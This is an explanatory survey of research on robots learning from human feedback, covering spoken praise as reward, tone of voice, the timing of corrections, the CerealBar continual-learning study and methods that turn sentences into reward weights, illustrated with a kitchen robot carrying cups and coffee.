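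The robot has to learn both these rates and which actions are right. It can use its current guess about the task to estimate the person's habits, then use those habits to improve the guess, and repeat. This procedure, called expectation maximisation, needs a list of possible tasks to choose from. It also works only while the person's silence depends on what the robot does. In a kitchen, the owner may be silent because they are on the phone, and a robot that doesn't detect this will mistake the silence for feedback.

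### Turning spoken praise into numbers

Unlike the feedback described so far, the feedback in *Dynamic Reward Shaping* (Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) was spoken. People commented while a simulated robot learned to navigate, and the system looked up a fixed reward for each word it recognised. Two later papers give different values for these rewards. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes a vocabulary of 250 words, with +50 for "excellent" and −50 for "terrible". *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Table Balancing Robot* (Jeon, Kim and Kang, 2021) cites +100 for "excellent" and −10 for "bad". Whichever values are right, the designers chose them in advance, and a word outside the list had no value. The system also accepted spoken instructions, which influenced the robot's next action.

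Jeon and colleagues used sentiment analysis instead of a word list to score each sentence between −1 and 1. Their robot had to help a person keep a table level. "Well done" scored 0.8, "Fine" 0.6 and "Try again" −0.5. The system added this score to a programmed reward of 0.5 for a level table or a penalty for a wrong move. The robot learned in simulation while a trainer watched and spoke into a microphone. They used a physical Nao robot only for a demonstration.

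Each run lasted 20,000 episodes, of which only 100 included spoken feedback. The team repeated each condition 30 times and counted how often the robot learned the best policy. With Adam, a common training algorithm, the robot learned it in 73 per cent of runs without speech, 96 per cent when all the speech came at the beginning, and 60 per cent when the trainer gave ten remarks every 2,000 episodes. With another training algorithm, the three figures were 80, 86 and 80 per cent, so early speech helped much less.

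The researchers think the occasional remarks disrupted learning that had begun to settle. This is likely, because the remarks counted as reward. A level table was worth 0.5 in most episodes but 1.3 when somebody said "Well done", so the value the robot was trying to estimate kept changing for reasons unrelated to the table.

Speech recognition got 86 per cent of the sentences right. The system treated unrecognised remarks as silence and used only the programmed reward, so the robot could learn despite recognition errors. The experiment had no condition with perfect recognition, so it did not measure how much the errors affected learning.

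### What recognition errors do to spoken guidance

Cruz, Twiefel and colleagues (2015), in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning through Speech Guidance in a Domestic Scenario*, used speech to suggest the robot's next action instead of judging its last one. They compared five microphones and found that learning was robust to wrong instructions caused by speech recognition errors. Cruz (2017) describes the setup in *Teaching Robots With Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated Baxter robot learned to wipe a table while an artificial teacher that knew the task occasionally played recordings of a person saying things like "take the sponge".

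At one metre, the system misrecognised 3 per cent of sentences with the best microphone and 30 per cent with the worst. Cruz calculated that the robot received a correct instruction on 17.5 per cent of steps with the best microphone and 12.6 per cent with the worst. With either microphone, it learned to finish the task in fewer actions than a robot without a teacher, and the difference between the microphones was not significant.

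This result looks surprising because another of Cruz's experiments, in which one program advised another, suggests that advice through a microphone should have been useless with 30 per cent of sentences misrecognised. When 95 per cent of the advice was right, the learner did about as well as with perfect advice. At 80 per cent, it did little better than with no advice. At 75 per cent, more advice made the results slightly worse.

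The design of the speech experiment probably explains much of the difference. The 33 sentences expressed only seven instructions, so hearing "grasp the sponge" instead of "lift the sponge" counted as an error but didn't change the instruction. The robot also ignored instructions for actions that a neural network predicted were impossible. A wrong instruction affected only the choice of action, and the programmed reward still depended on how well that action turned out. But if a robot mishears "no" as "good" and has no other reward, nothing corrects the mistake.

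### Tone of voice

"No" can be a sharp warning or a mild remark, but a transcript records both as the same word. In 2007, Kim and Scassellati used the sound of a person's voice to teach a physical humanoid robot to wave. A classifier trained beforehand labeled the sound as approval or disapproval, and the robot used that label as its reward.

In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues recorded people speaking freely to a physical robot dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. The speakers used strongly emotional tones without being asked. They also changed what they said depending on how the robot had performed earlier, which supports COACH's assumption for spoken feedback as well as feedback given with sliders. They often spoke before the dinosaur had finished moving, which makes it harder to tell which action they meant.

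Knierim and colleagues restricted teachers to the words "yes" and "no" to separate tone from content. In 14 sessions, a teacher guided a simulated robot that had to deliver a nut to a squirrel and avoid bombs. The teacher thought the robot was learning from their voice, but a second participant, who didn't know the task, was listening to the teacher and steering it. Teachers again gave more positive than negative feedback. "No" was significantly louder or softer than "yes" in 13 of the 14 sessions, and it was generally louder. The researchers had asked teachers to speak as they would to a two-year-old, which probably exaggerated the differences.

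Tone was much less useful for measuring how good an action was. The team gave "yes" a positive sign and "no" a negative one, multiplied this by loudness, and compared the result with the action's advantage. The correlation was significant in only three sessions, and in one of them it was in the wrong direction. However, the team calculated advantage assuming the robot would act perfectly from then on, rather than comparing each action with what the learner usually did. The test therefore can't rule out that tone expresses surprise when the learner improves or relapses.

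After the sessions, the team also trained TAMER on the four that had complete recordings, with and without tone. For three of the four teachers, adding tone significantly increased the number of situations in which the robot would choose the best action, but there was no significant increase across the whole group. This suggests that tone is worth studying further, but four teachers are too few to establish that it helps in general.

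### Interpreting a remark in context

Jeon and colleagues' sentiment analysis gives "Try again" the same score whether the robot has dropped the cup or has just made its best attempt so far. A large language model can take the remark along with the owner's request, the robot's recent actions and its earlier results. That could help it tell a hint about the next action from a judgement of the last one, or identify when "good" refers to an improvement. Robot systems such as Google's already have much of this context.

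The designer would still need to choose how the robot uses each remark after the language model interprets it. A hint could restrict the robot's next choice, praise for an improvement could go to COACH, and simple encouragement could leave the policy unchanged. If the language model instead turns every remark into a score and adds it to the reward, the robot can still earn more reward by circling with the cup than by handing it over.

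## Which action is a spoken "no" about?

A robot keeps moving while a person reacts to it. When the kitchen robot reaches for the red cup, its owner needs a moment to notice and speak, and by then the robot may already be opening its hand. Before the robot can use "no" as a reward, a comparison or a label, it has to solve the credit assignment problem by working out which movement the word refers to.

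Suhr and Artzi (2022), in *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, worked on this problem with button presses, which are easier to timestamp than speech. They used CerealBar, a game in which a leader and a follower move around a simulated 3D world and collect sets of matching cards. A person played the leader and typed instructions to the follower, a neural network that could step forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or stop. At any time while the follower moved, the leader could press a button or key for "good" or "bad". The follower learned only between rounds of games, when Suhr and Artzi trained a new version.

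### Matching a press to a movement

Each positive press counts as 1 and each negative press as −1. The reward for action i is

rᵢ = sgn Σ { fⱼ : wᵢ < tⱼ − d ≤ wᵢ₊₁ }

where wᵢ is the time when action i starts, tⱼ is the time of press j, and fⱼ is its value. The constant d allows 0.2 seconds for the person to react. The formula moves every press back by 0.2 seconds and adds up the presses that then fall between the start of one action and the start of the next. The sign function, sgn, reduces the total to 1, 0 or −1, so three angry presses count the same as one. If the total is 0, or nobody pressed anything, the action gets no reward and training skips it.

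Suppose the kitchen robot turns to the shelf at 0 seconds, reaches for the red cup at 0.6, opens its hand at 1.2 and starts closing it around the cup at 1.8. The owner objects to the reach by pressing a button at 1.3 seconds. Subtracting 0.2 gives 1.1, when the robot was still reaching, so the reach gets the −1. Without the subtraction, the −1 would go to opening the hand, which the robot also needs to do to pick up the blue cup.

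Suppose the owner says "no" instead, and the speech recogniser delivers the word at 2.0 seconds, 0.7 seconds later than the press. The same formula gives 1.8 seconds, so the robot applies the "no" to opening the hand. If the word had arrived a hundredth of a second later, the robot would have applied it to closing the hand, but in neither case does the robot learn anything about choosing the right cup.

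A delay of 0.7 seconds is realistic, because many voice systems wait for silence before they treat a remark as finished. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, tested two common software frameworks whose default settings require at least 0.2 and 0.55 seconds of silence. A short wait makes a system interrupt people who have only paused. In Turkish speech, according to *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026), a system with a fixed wait has to allow 1.38 seconds if it is to interrupt no more than 10 per cent of pauses. If the owner finishes saying "no" at 1.3 seconds, the three cases compare as follows:

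| How the objection arrives | Time recorded | Minus 0.2 seconds | Movement blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 1.3 s | 1.1 s | Reaching for the red cup |
| "No", recognised 0.7 seconds later | 2.0 s | 1.8 s | Opening the hand |
| "No", received after 1.38 seconds of silence | 2.68 s | 2.48 s | Closing the hand |

The designer could correct the second case by subtracting 0.9 seconds instead of 0.2, but this works only if the delay is always the same. If the owner says "No, not that one, the blue one", a system that waits for the end of the sentence receives the "no" a second or two later than if the owner had said "no" alone. Newer recognisers can also vary how long they wait. The one in *The Trade-off Was in the Labels* (2026) marks the end of a turn itself, as part of the transcript. In one example, it waited through two pauses in a dictated number and then marked the end 0.42 seconds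 after the last digit.

The time when the person said "no" is a better guide to which action they meant than the time when the transcript arrived. GPT-Live, an OpenAI speech model that listens and speaks without separate stages, returns a start and end time for every word. However, these times are positions in the audio, and Popoca Moran and colleagues found that they ran ahead of the computer's clock by 811 milliseconds over 119 seconds in a typical call. After about a minute and a half, that error would be as long as one of the kitchen robot's movements, so the robot would have to realign the two clocks regularly. It would also need to log when each movement became visible, as Suhr and Artzi did by timing each action from the start of its animation on the leader's screen.

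### Reaction times vary too

Even with perfect timestamps, the person's own delay remains, and it isn't a constant 0.2 seconds. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two robot operators 100 videos of failed attempts, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second, even though the operators had already seen the videos. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The variation comes partly from judgement rather than reflexes, since a person can see a mistake coming and wait to see whether the robot recovers.

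People can also object too early for the formula to work. In the robot dinosaur experiment, they often spoke before the robot had finished moving. Suppose the kitchen robot's owner sees the arm heading for the red cup and says "no" to stop the hand from closing. The formula can't connect the "no" to the hand closing, because it shifts the word back in time and the hand hasn't closed yet.

Stopping the robot is much simpler than teaching it. In *VoiceGuard* (2026), a person said "stop" while a physical arm beside a wheelchair tray approached an object. The arm halted in all 20 trials, a median of 210 milliseconds after the word ended. It didn't have to identify which movement was wrong, because "stop" applies to whatever the arm is doing, and the system didn't learn from the word.

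Some words, such as an "ok" that a listener might say to show attention, aren't about any action. Popoca Moran and colleagues played a recording of such an "ok" over a voice agent that was negotiating a price. This ended in a registered agreement in 3 of 15 calls with one framework and 2 of 15 with the other. A robot that made the same mistake would treat its owner's "ok" as a reward for whatever it was doing at the time.

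### Spreading the reward backwards

The formula gave a reward to only about 63 per cent of the follower's actions. Leaders may also have meant a press to cover several steps, such as when they waited to see where the follower was going before objecting. Suhr and Artzi therefore gave each unrewarded action the reward of the next rewarded one, if that one came within eight actions. This raised the share of actions with a reward to 82 per cent. In a hand-checked sample of 100 instructions, the error rate stayed at about 7 per cent.

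In the kitchen example, the turn towards the shelf has no reward of its own, so it also gets the reach's −1. This penalty is misplaced, because the blue cup is on the same shelf. Opening and closing the hand get no reward, because no later action has one to pass back.

Suhr and Artzi added exceptions after looking at common errors in their data. They didn't spread a negative reward for stopping to earlier actions. If the follower picked up or put back a card and the leader objected, the researchers discarded the actions that came after it. If a leader praised a step that completed an invalid set of cards, the researchers discarded that step and didn't spread its reward. The last two rules depend on the game, so a household robot would need its own rules.

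Spreading mattered less than the researchers had expected. In a second experiment, a follower trained without it reached 78.1 per cent accuracy in the third round, compared with 80.3 per cent for one trained with it, but soon caught up.

### Learning from old feedback

Suhr and Artzi treated learning as a contextual bandit problem, a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which each action is judged only by its immediate reward. This is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. As with TAMER, the follower can't gain by going in circles to collect praise. The method also needs less data than one that estimates long-term consequences, but it relies on the leader's judgement and the spreading rule to penalise an action that causes trouble later.

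For an instruction x, an observation o and an action a with reward r, the training step is

Δ = c × r × ∇ log π(a | x, o)

c = min(1, π(a | x, o) / π_old(a | x, o))

Without c, this is COACH's update. The weight c is necessary because Suhr and Artzi reused feedback from all earlier rounds, when the follower had a different policy, π_old.

Suppose the kitchen robot chose the red cup 80 per cent of the time when its owner said "no", and now chooses it only 20 per cent of the time. Then c is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and the old objection has a quarter of its original weight, because the robot has mostly learned to avoid the red cup. This weighting also keeps training stable. The gradient ∇ log π equals ∇π divided by π, so it can become very large when repeated objections push an action's probability towards zero. Multiplying by π / π_old cancels the division by π.

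Old praise, in contrast, would count too much without the limit of 1. If the robot used to choose the blue cup 20 per cent of the time and now chooses it 80 per cent of the time, the ratio is 4, so old praise would count four times as much, even though the robot already usually chooses that cup.

The follower was an ensemble of ten networks that voted on each action. Suhr and Artzi retrained all ten from scratch after every round, which took about 29 hours per network. A leader who objected to a wrong turn could therefore see the follower keep making the same mistake for the rest of the game.

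### Eleven rounds of games

The first follower learned from 8,790 instructions in games between two people. Suhr and Artzi then ran eleven rounds with paid workers, who gave it 46,573 instructions in 3,368 games. After each round, other workers watched a sample of the follower's movements and judged whether it had carried out the instruction. Accuracy rose from 66.7 to 82.1 per cent, with most of the gain in the first six rounds. The share of actions that leaders marked as bad fell from 10.1 to 4.7 per cent.

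At 20 instructions a day, a household would need more than six years to give as many. The leaders also gave feedback unusually often. They could decide when to press, but workers had to give feedback on more than 75 per cent of their instructions to join a group with 50 per cent higher bonuses, an incentive that someone waiting for a cup doesn't have.

The second experiment compared several ways of training over five rounds, with 200 games per version in each round. In one version, Suhr and Artzi discarded all negative feedback before training. Its accuracy kept up at first, but by the fourth round it was 76.8 per cent, against 81.0 per cent for the version that used all the feedback. Discarding objections slowed learning even though they were much rarer than praise. A household robot may therefore learn more slowly if its owner is too polite to complain.

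Another version started with only 2,114 instructions from games between people, about a quarter of the usual amount. Its accuracy rose from 34.8 to 64.2 per cent, so the method can improve a very weak policy. But leaders rated only 2 per cent of its first-round games positively, and unpaid users might have given up long before the fifth round. A third version learned from additional games between people instead of feedback. It did about as well as the version that learned from button presses, but feedback was much cheaper to collect.

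### Did the robot improve, or did the people?

Part of the rise in accuracy from 66.7 to 82.1 per cent may come from the leaders, who were learning too. Over the eleven rounds, the share of instructions that named several cards fell from 6.5 to 3.7 per cent, while the share that named exactly one rose from 81.5 to 88.7 per cent. Instructions with several cards are harder to follow, so accuracy can rise when leaders give fewer of them, even if the follower hasn't changed.

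Suhr and Artzi therefore brought back the first follower and ran it alongside the last one. They assigned the two at random in 571 new games, without telling the leaders which one they had. The first follower now scored 70.4 per cent, 3.7 points more than at the start, although its policy had not changed. The last one scored 83.6 per cent. People's adaptation accounts for about a fifth of the total difference of 16.9 points, and the follower's learning accounts for the remaining 13.2 points. A separate test on recorded games between people, where nobody could adapt to the follower, also showed an improvement.

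Researchers studying a learning robot have to keep a copy of its original policy and, at the end, test it alongside the updated one over the same period, with people drawn from the same group. They should assign the versions at random, hide which is which, and judge both by the same standard. A before-and-after comparison can't replace this, because people may also change how they speak to the robot. Someone who says "the blue one" in the first week may have learned to say "the blue cup on the left" by the tenth. In a household with one owner, the robot could switch between its old and new policies on randomly chosen days.

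The comparison may still be biased, because leaders who have practised with recent versions could phrase instructions in ways that suit the last follower better than the first. Testing both followers on newcomers would help show how much this matters, but Suhr and Artzi leave the effect of new users to later work.

### Using the timing of corrections as evidence

Suhr and Artzi treat a late reaction as an error to subtract. Several studies from 2026 instead use when a person steps in as evidence about what went wrong. People in these studies pushed the robot or took over its controls, so the results may not apply to spoken objections.

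In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm as it put shapes into coloured holes. When something looked wrong, people grabbed the gripper and moved it. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed a preset plan. Combining the time of the grab with its position and initial direction gave a better early estimate of the intended hole than position and direction alone. Timing no longer improved the estimate once the analysis included corrections from the last tenth of the movement, when the gripper was usually near the hole. It also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper close to the right place.

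*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) creates preference pairs from 876 of the same corrections. One method assumes that the robot's behaviour looks increasingly bad to the person until they step in, so it ranks each moment above the one after it. Another ranks the corrected movement above the one the robot had planned. The first was better at predicting when a person would step in, and the second was better at inferring the goal. Shuffling the order of the values before a correction made most predictions worse, which suggests that people respond to a trend rather than a single bad moment. However, no robot has yet learned a policy from these preferences.

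In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot during training and tended to take control when its progress stalled. If spoken objections follow the same pattern, a "no" may refer to several seconds without progress, and attributing it to one movement would be a mistake.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, look for the faulty stretch in what the robot did. If a person takes control and completes the task, ordinary reinforcement learning passes the reward for success back to the mistake that made the rescue necessary. To prevent this, a neural network trained on 20 demonstrations estimates from camera images and the arm's position how far the task has progressed. If the estimate drops before a takeover, the method lowers the value of the actions from the start of the drop, t_a, to the recovery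 or takeover, t_r. The weight of the reduction is

ω(t) = exp(−β × (t_r − t) / (t_r − t_a))

With β at 2, for example, the last action gets the full reduction, one halfway through gets 37 per cent of it, and the first gets 14 per cent. A physical arm learned five tasks this way while people supervised it and took control when necessary. Its average success rate was 82.5 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for a method without this adjustment.

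Another option is to ask people how late they were. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe a robot that drifts off its path and heads for a tree. If a person takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. In their experiments, people took over a simulated car, then labelled each takeover on a four-point scale from a minor mistake to one that was too late to fix. The method used these labels to work out which earlier driving was risky. On a simulated highway, 34 per cent of drives ended in a crash or another serious error, compared with 85 per cent for a method that ignored the delay. At a junction, the figures were 40 and 45 per cent. A kitchen robot could ask a similar question after an objection, such as "Was it already wrong when I reached for the cup?", though the owner might not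 want to answer every time.

A description in words can provide information that timing doesn't. In Bahety, Peri and colleagues' *OopsieRecover* (2026), a person took control of a robot and also described the problem, for example by telling it to keep a mug upright when placing it on a plate. The steps just before the takeover showed when the problem arose, and the description identified which feature of the movement mattered. The system used five to eight such corrections per task to build rules for choosing among the movements that a VLA model proposed, without retraining the model. On physical robots, it completed 61 per cent of the task on average, against 35 per cent for the next-best method.

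## How can a sentence be turned into a reward?

Someone who tells a robot to keep a mug upright has named the aspect of its movement that bothers them. A robot can use such a remark directly if its reward is built from aspects of this kind, which researchers call features. The usual form is a weighted sum:

R = w₁ × closeness to the laptop + w₂ × speed + w₃ × tilt of the cup

Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying coffee past its owner's laptop, and it can calculate each feature as a number from 0 to 1 for any movement it plans. The weights describe what the owner wants, such as −5 for closeness to the laptop, −1 for speed and −10 for tilt. The robot multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results, so a route with a closeness of 0.8, a speed of 0.5 and a tilt of 0.1 scores −5.5. A detour that lowers the closeness to 0.2 scores −2.5, so the robot takes the detour. Someone in a hurry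 might give speed a positive weight. Only the proportions between the weights matter, since doubling all three doesn't change which route scores highest.

Three weights are much easier to learn than the millions of parameters in a neural network. A new weight can also take effect immediately, because the robot can search again for the movement with the highest reward instead of retraining a policy.

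### Updating the weights after one sentence

The owner says, "Keep it further from the laptop." To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the robot considers only closeness and speed. It starts with no opinion about either weight, so its belief about each is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 25. A program interprets the sentence as a score of −8 for closeness, with an error variance of 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives

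new variance = 1 / (1/25 + 1/0.5) = 0.49

new mean = 0.49 × (−8 / 0.5) = −7.8

The score of −8 is invented, but Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, used this kind of update with the same two variances. Their method can also handle a bare "no". If the robot has just moved fast and close to the laptop, "no" counts as a score for the average of the two weights. The table gives the robot's beliefs as means and standard deviations:

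| Remark | Weight of closeness | Weight of speed |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 ± 5 | 0 ± 5 |
| "Keep it further from the laptop" | −7.8 ± 0.7 | 0 ± 5 |
| "No" | −7.7 ± 3.6 | −7.7 ± 3.6 |

After the "no", the robot can roughly estimate the sum of the two weights, but its uncertainty about the difference between them is unchanged. The full sentence determines the weight of closeness but gives no information about the weight of speed.

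This can still leave the robot unsure which way to go. Suppose one route has a closeness of 0.2 and a speed of 0.9, while another has a closeness of 0.4 and a speed of 0.3. The first keeps the coffee further from the laptop, as the owner asked. But the owner may dislike speed even more, and given the robot's beliefs, there is a 30 per cent chance that they would prefer the second route.

The owner also doesn't say how much further, so the designer or the program has to supply the −8. If that number is too small, repeating the complaint barely helps. A second "Keep it further from the laptop" moves the mean only from −7.8 to −7.9, because the robot treats it as confirmation of the same score. The owner also hasn't said whether they would object to coffee near a phone, or to an empty cup near the laptop.

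### Three learners and their human teachers

Sumers and colleagues tested their method in a computer game where a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. Each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points. Its colour determined whether it added or subtracted points, and its shape determined how many, but only the teacher could see the values. After each of ten levels, the teacher typed chat messages to the learner.

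At first, people played both roles, in 104 pairs. Their messages fell into three kinds, and the method looks for the relevant features in a different place for each:

- An evaluation, such as "good job", is about the features of what the learner has just done.
- A correction, such as "top left would have been better", is about the features of what it should have done.
- A description, such as "yellow is bad", names the features itself.

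Evaluations appeared in 63 per cent of levels, descriptions in 34 per cent and corrections in 6 per cent. Teachers tended to start with descriptions and switch to evaluations as the learner improved.

Sumers and colleagues then built three artificial learners. The literal learner sorted each message into one of the three kinds, scored it with standard sentiment analysis, and updated its weights as in the laptop example. The pragmatic learner did the same but added two rules about what people leave unsaid. It counted a neutral message as praise, since a teacher who wrote only "pink circles" usually meant they were worth collecting. It also lowered the weights of all features a message didn't mention, on the assumption that teachers mention what matters. The third learner was a small neural network trained on 388 levels from the human pairs to predict the weights from a message and the learner's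 behaviour.

Another 148 people taught these learners live, and the learners updated their weights after every level. The researchers also tested them on stored descriptions from many different teachers. Scores are percentages of the highest possible score:

| Learner | Live, with one teacher | Stored descriptions from many teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7 | 40.6 |
| Pragmatic | 42.8 | 58.2 |
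| Neural network | 35.0 | 53.2 |
| Human | 44.3 | not tested |

The pragmatic learner did almost as well as the human learners, even though the humans saw their score after each level. The network did much better than the literal learner on descriptions from many teachers, but only equalled it with a single teacher. Sumers and colleagues suspect that the network was vulnerable to individual teachers' ways of expressing themselves, which would be a handicap in a household with one owner. It also misread negative descriptions, such as "Too close to the laptop", which were rare in its training data but which a kitchen robot would probably hear often.

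The pragmatic rules suit a game in which teachers mostly point out what is worth collecting. In the kitchen, a person who shouts "The laptop!" is giving a warning, but the first rule would treat it as a recommendation.

### What "a bit slower" adds to a comparison

Choosing the better of two trajectories, as in standard RLHF, provides at most one bit of information. A person who watches one trajectory and says "a bit slower" has chosen both a feature and a direction. If there are five features that could each be increased or decreased, the remark is one of ten possibilities and provides up to 3.3 bits. The choice of feature is informative because the person could have complained about the height of the arm or its distance from the stove instead.

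Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, used both parts of this information. Their method doesn't need a list of features in advance, but it does need to learn how sentences relate to movements:

1. **Match sentences to differences.** One neural network turns a trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and another turns a sentence into a list of the same length, ψ. The training data consist of two trajectories, A and B, and a sentence that describes how B differs from A, such as "move faster". Training minimizes −log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A)), so ψ comes to point in the direction from A to B.
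2. **Imagine an improvement.** When a person comments on a trajectory with the numbers φ, the method adds the sentence to it. The sum φ + ψ stands for an imaginary trajectory that is like the first one but slower.
3. **Create preference pairs.** The imaginary trajectory counts as better than the one the person saw. It also counts as better than the trajectories that other remarks would have produced, because the person chose this remark over those. A reward model then learns from both kinds of pair with the Bradley–Terry formula.

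The networks matched new sentences to the right direction of change 85 per cent of the time in one simulated environment and 83 per cent in the other. The words "a bit" probably have little effect, because the example sentences describe only the direction of a change and training gives all sentence vectors about the same length in this space.

Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler method without a reward, in which the robot responds to each remark by choosing the stored trajectory that best fits it. In simulation, this improved the robot's behaviour, but the robot never reached the best trajectory. The method ignored earlier remarks at each step, so the robot could go back and forth between two fairly good trajectories. A kitchen robot might slow down when asked, then speed up again when told to keep away from the laptop. A reward model avoids this because it learns from all the remarks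 together.

Ten people tried the reward-learning method on a physical arm that had to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan. They typed their remarks, and the robot learned during the session. Each person answered 20 queries with language and 20 by comparing two trajectories, in varying order. Average survey scores were 23.9 per cent higher for language, and language queries took 11.3 per cent less time each, including the typing. Nine people found language time-efficient, and one found comparisons time-efficient. However, eight found comparisons convenient, while six found language convenient.

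This experiment measured time per query and satisfaction, not how many queries language saves. People rated the learned behaviour higher overall with language, which suggests that the robot could have learned from fewer queries. Bıyık, one of the researchers, describes learning from language as almost twice as fast as learning from comparisons. Because each query took only 11.3 per cent less time, the robot would need about 44 per cent fewer queries to halve the total time, but Bıyık gives no measurement to confirm this.

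The choice of what to show the person could reduce the number further. Yang and colleagues picked trajectories at random. In a follow-up, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) used active learning to look for the most informative ones. Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024) also used active learning, with a language model that helps estimate a person's likely preferences from both their remarks and their rankings of trajectories.

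### Combining a sentence with a push

People standing next to a robot can also push its arm out of the way. A push shows exactly how the movement should change but not why. If the owner pushes the arm away from the laptop and the push also slows it down, the robot may conclude that the owner wanted it to move more slowly.

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, use language to resolve this ambiguity. When a person pushes and speaks at the same time, one request to a large language model determines which features the sentence is about. A second request produces a suggested change in each weight, μ, and a level of confidence in it. The new weight of each feature is

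w + (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

ΔΦ is how much the push changed the feature. The variance σ² is small if the language model is confident and large if it isn't. Λ determines how strongly the robot keeps a feature's weight near its old value. It is about 1 for features the sentence mentions and about a million for all others, which practically freezes their weights.

Suppose the push lowers closeness to the laptop by 0.5 and the language model suggests lowering the weight of closeness by 2. If the model is confident and σ² is 0.06, the weight falls by 1.9, close to the suggestion. If the person only said "Careful!" and σ² is 16, the weight falls by 0.6, close to the 0.5 from the push alone. In the first case, the weight of speed hardly changes, even if the push changed the arm's speed, because the person's sentence was only about the laptop.

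μ is a change from the present weight, unlike the score of −8 in the earlier example, so an owner can lower the weight again by repeating "further from the laptop". But to keep learning stable, the system limits μ to five times ΔΦ, the change that the push made in the feature. Without a push, ΔΦ and the limit are both 0, and the sentence has no effect. Abi Nader and colleagues leave learning from speech alone to future work.

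They first tested the method with simulated people who corrected a simulated car as it drove past traffic cones, puddles and other cars. The error in the learned weights fell as follows:

| Road scene | Push only | Push and sentence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Three lanes, with a car | 0.45 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Four lanes, with several cars | 0.32 | 0.21 | 35% |

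The reduction of over 70 per cent given in the paper's summary holds for the two simplest scenes but not for the busier ones. Vague language still helped. Averaged over the four scenes, the error was 0.51 without words, 0.28 with "Be careful" and 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone".

In two further studies, again with simulated machines, people spoke into a laptop's microphone and the system learned during the session. Twelve expert users corrected a robot arm with a hand-held controller, and 15 non-experts corrected the car with a steering wheel. For the experts, language alone worked about as well as language with a push, although the language model still received information about the push. For the non-experts, using the wheel and language together led to significantly lower error than using either alone. They preferred the combination to both, but didn't find it significantly easier to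 use than the wheel alone.

The push also helped with mistakes in speech. One participant said "coin" instead of "cone", and the language model worked out the meaning because the scene contained a cone but no coin. Another told the car to stay away from an obstacle while accidentally steering towards it, and the method avoided the wrong lesson it would have learned from the steering alone. Each correction took about three to six seconds to process, mostly for recording, transcription and the two requests to the language model. That is slow for a moving arm, though Abi Nader and colleagues expect that faster models could reduce it to less than a second.

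### Using language to ignore irrelevant details

Speech can also help a robot that learns from demonstrations. Suppose the owner sits on the far side of the laptop and guides the robot's arm in a curve around it. The robot could infer that it should avoid the laptop, come close to the owner, or always move in curves. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, usually needs many of them to rule out accidental patterns.

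Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, reduce this number with written instructions. Their robot hands over a coffee mug, and 19 numbers represent each moment, such as the positions of its gripper, the laptop and the person. For an instruction like "Stay away from the laptop", a large language model marks which numbers are relevant. During training, the method randomly changes each irrelevant number and penalizes the reward model if its output changes too. Here, the reward model learns to ignore where the person is sitting.

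With the penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mark from the language model. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but a wrong mark would then remove information that the robot needs. In simulation, a method that received the same instructions but no marks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well.

People also give incomplete instructions, such as "Stay away" without saying from what. Hwang and colleagues gave the language model the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked it to explain the difference. The model recovered the intended instruction 76.4 per cent of the time, though it had only three objects to choose from. After it clarified the vague instructions, 71 per cent of the numbers it marked as relevant really were, up from 53 per cent.

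The researchers also used 1,200 demonstrations in which two experts guided a physical arm by hand. When the robot chose movements using its learned reward, the gap between them and the best available ones was 45 per cent smaller than with the unmarked method. All learning took place after the demonstrations, and nobody spoke to the robot. The main obstacle to using the method in a household is that it still needs demonstrations, although language reduces their number.

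### Complaints about a missing feature

All these methods assume the robot can represent what the person is talking about. Suppose the kitchen robot's reward includes closeness to the laptop and speed, but not tilt. The robot carries the coffee quickly past the laptop, tilts the cup, and spills some.

If the owner says "no", the robot updates its weights as in the earlier table, to −7.7 for closeness and −7.7 for speed. It will now move slowly and keep away from the laptop, but it may still tilt the cup. Ten such complaints bring both weights to −8.0 and make the robot about three times as certain of their sum, even though none of them was about either feature. If the owner says "Keep it level" instead, the program finds no matching feature and the robot learns nothing. That is less harmful, but repeating the sentence has no effect.

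Some non-experts in the driving study ran into this problem when they told the car to "move to the right lane". One of the car's six features measured how well it stayed centred in a lane, but none measured which lane it was in. QuickLAP then reasonably relied more on the steering wheel, but no combination of the six weights can express a lasting preference for the right lane.

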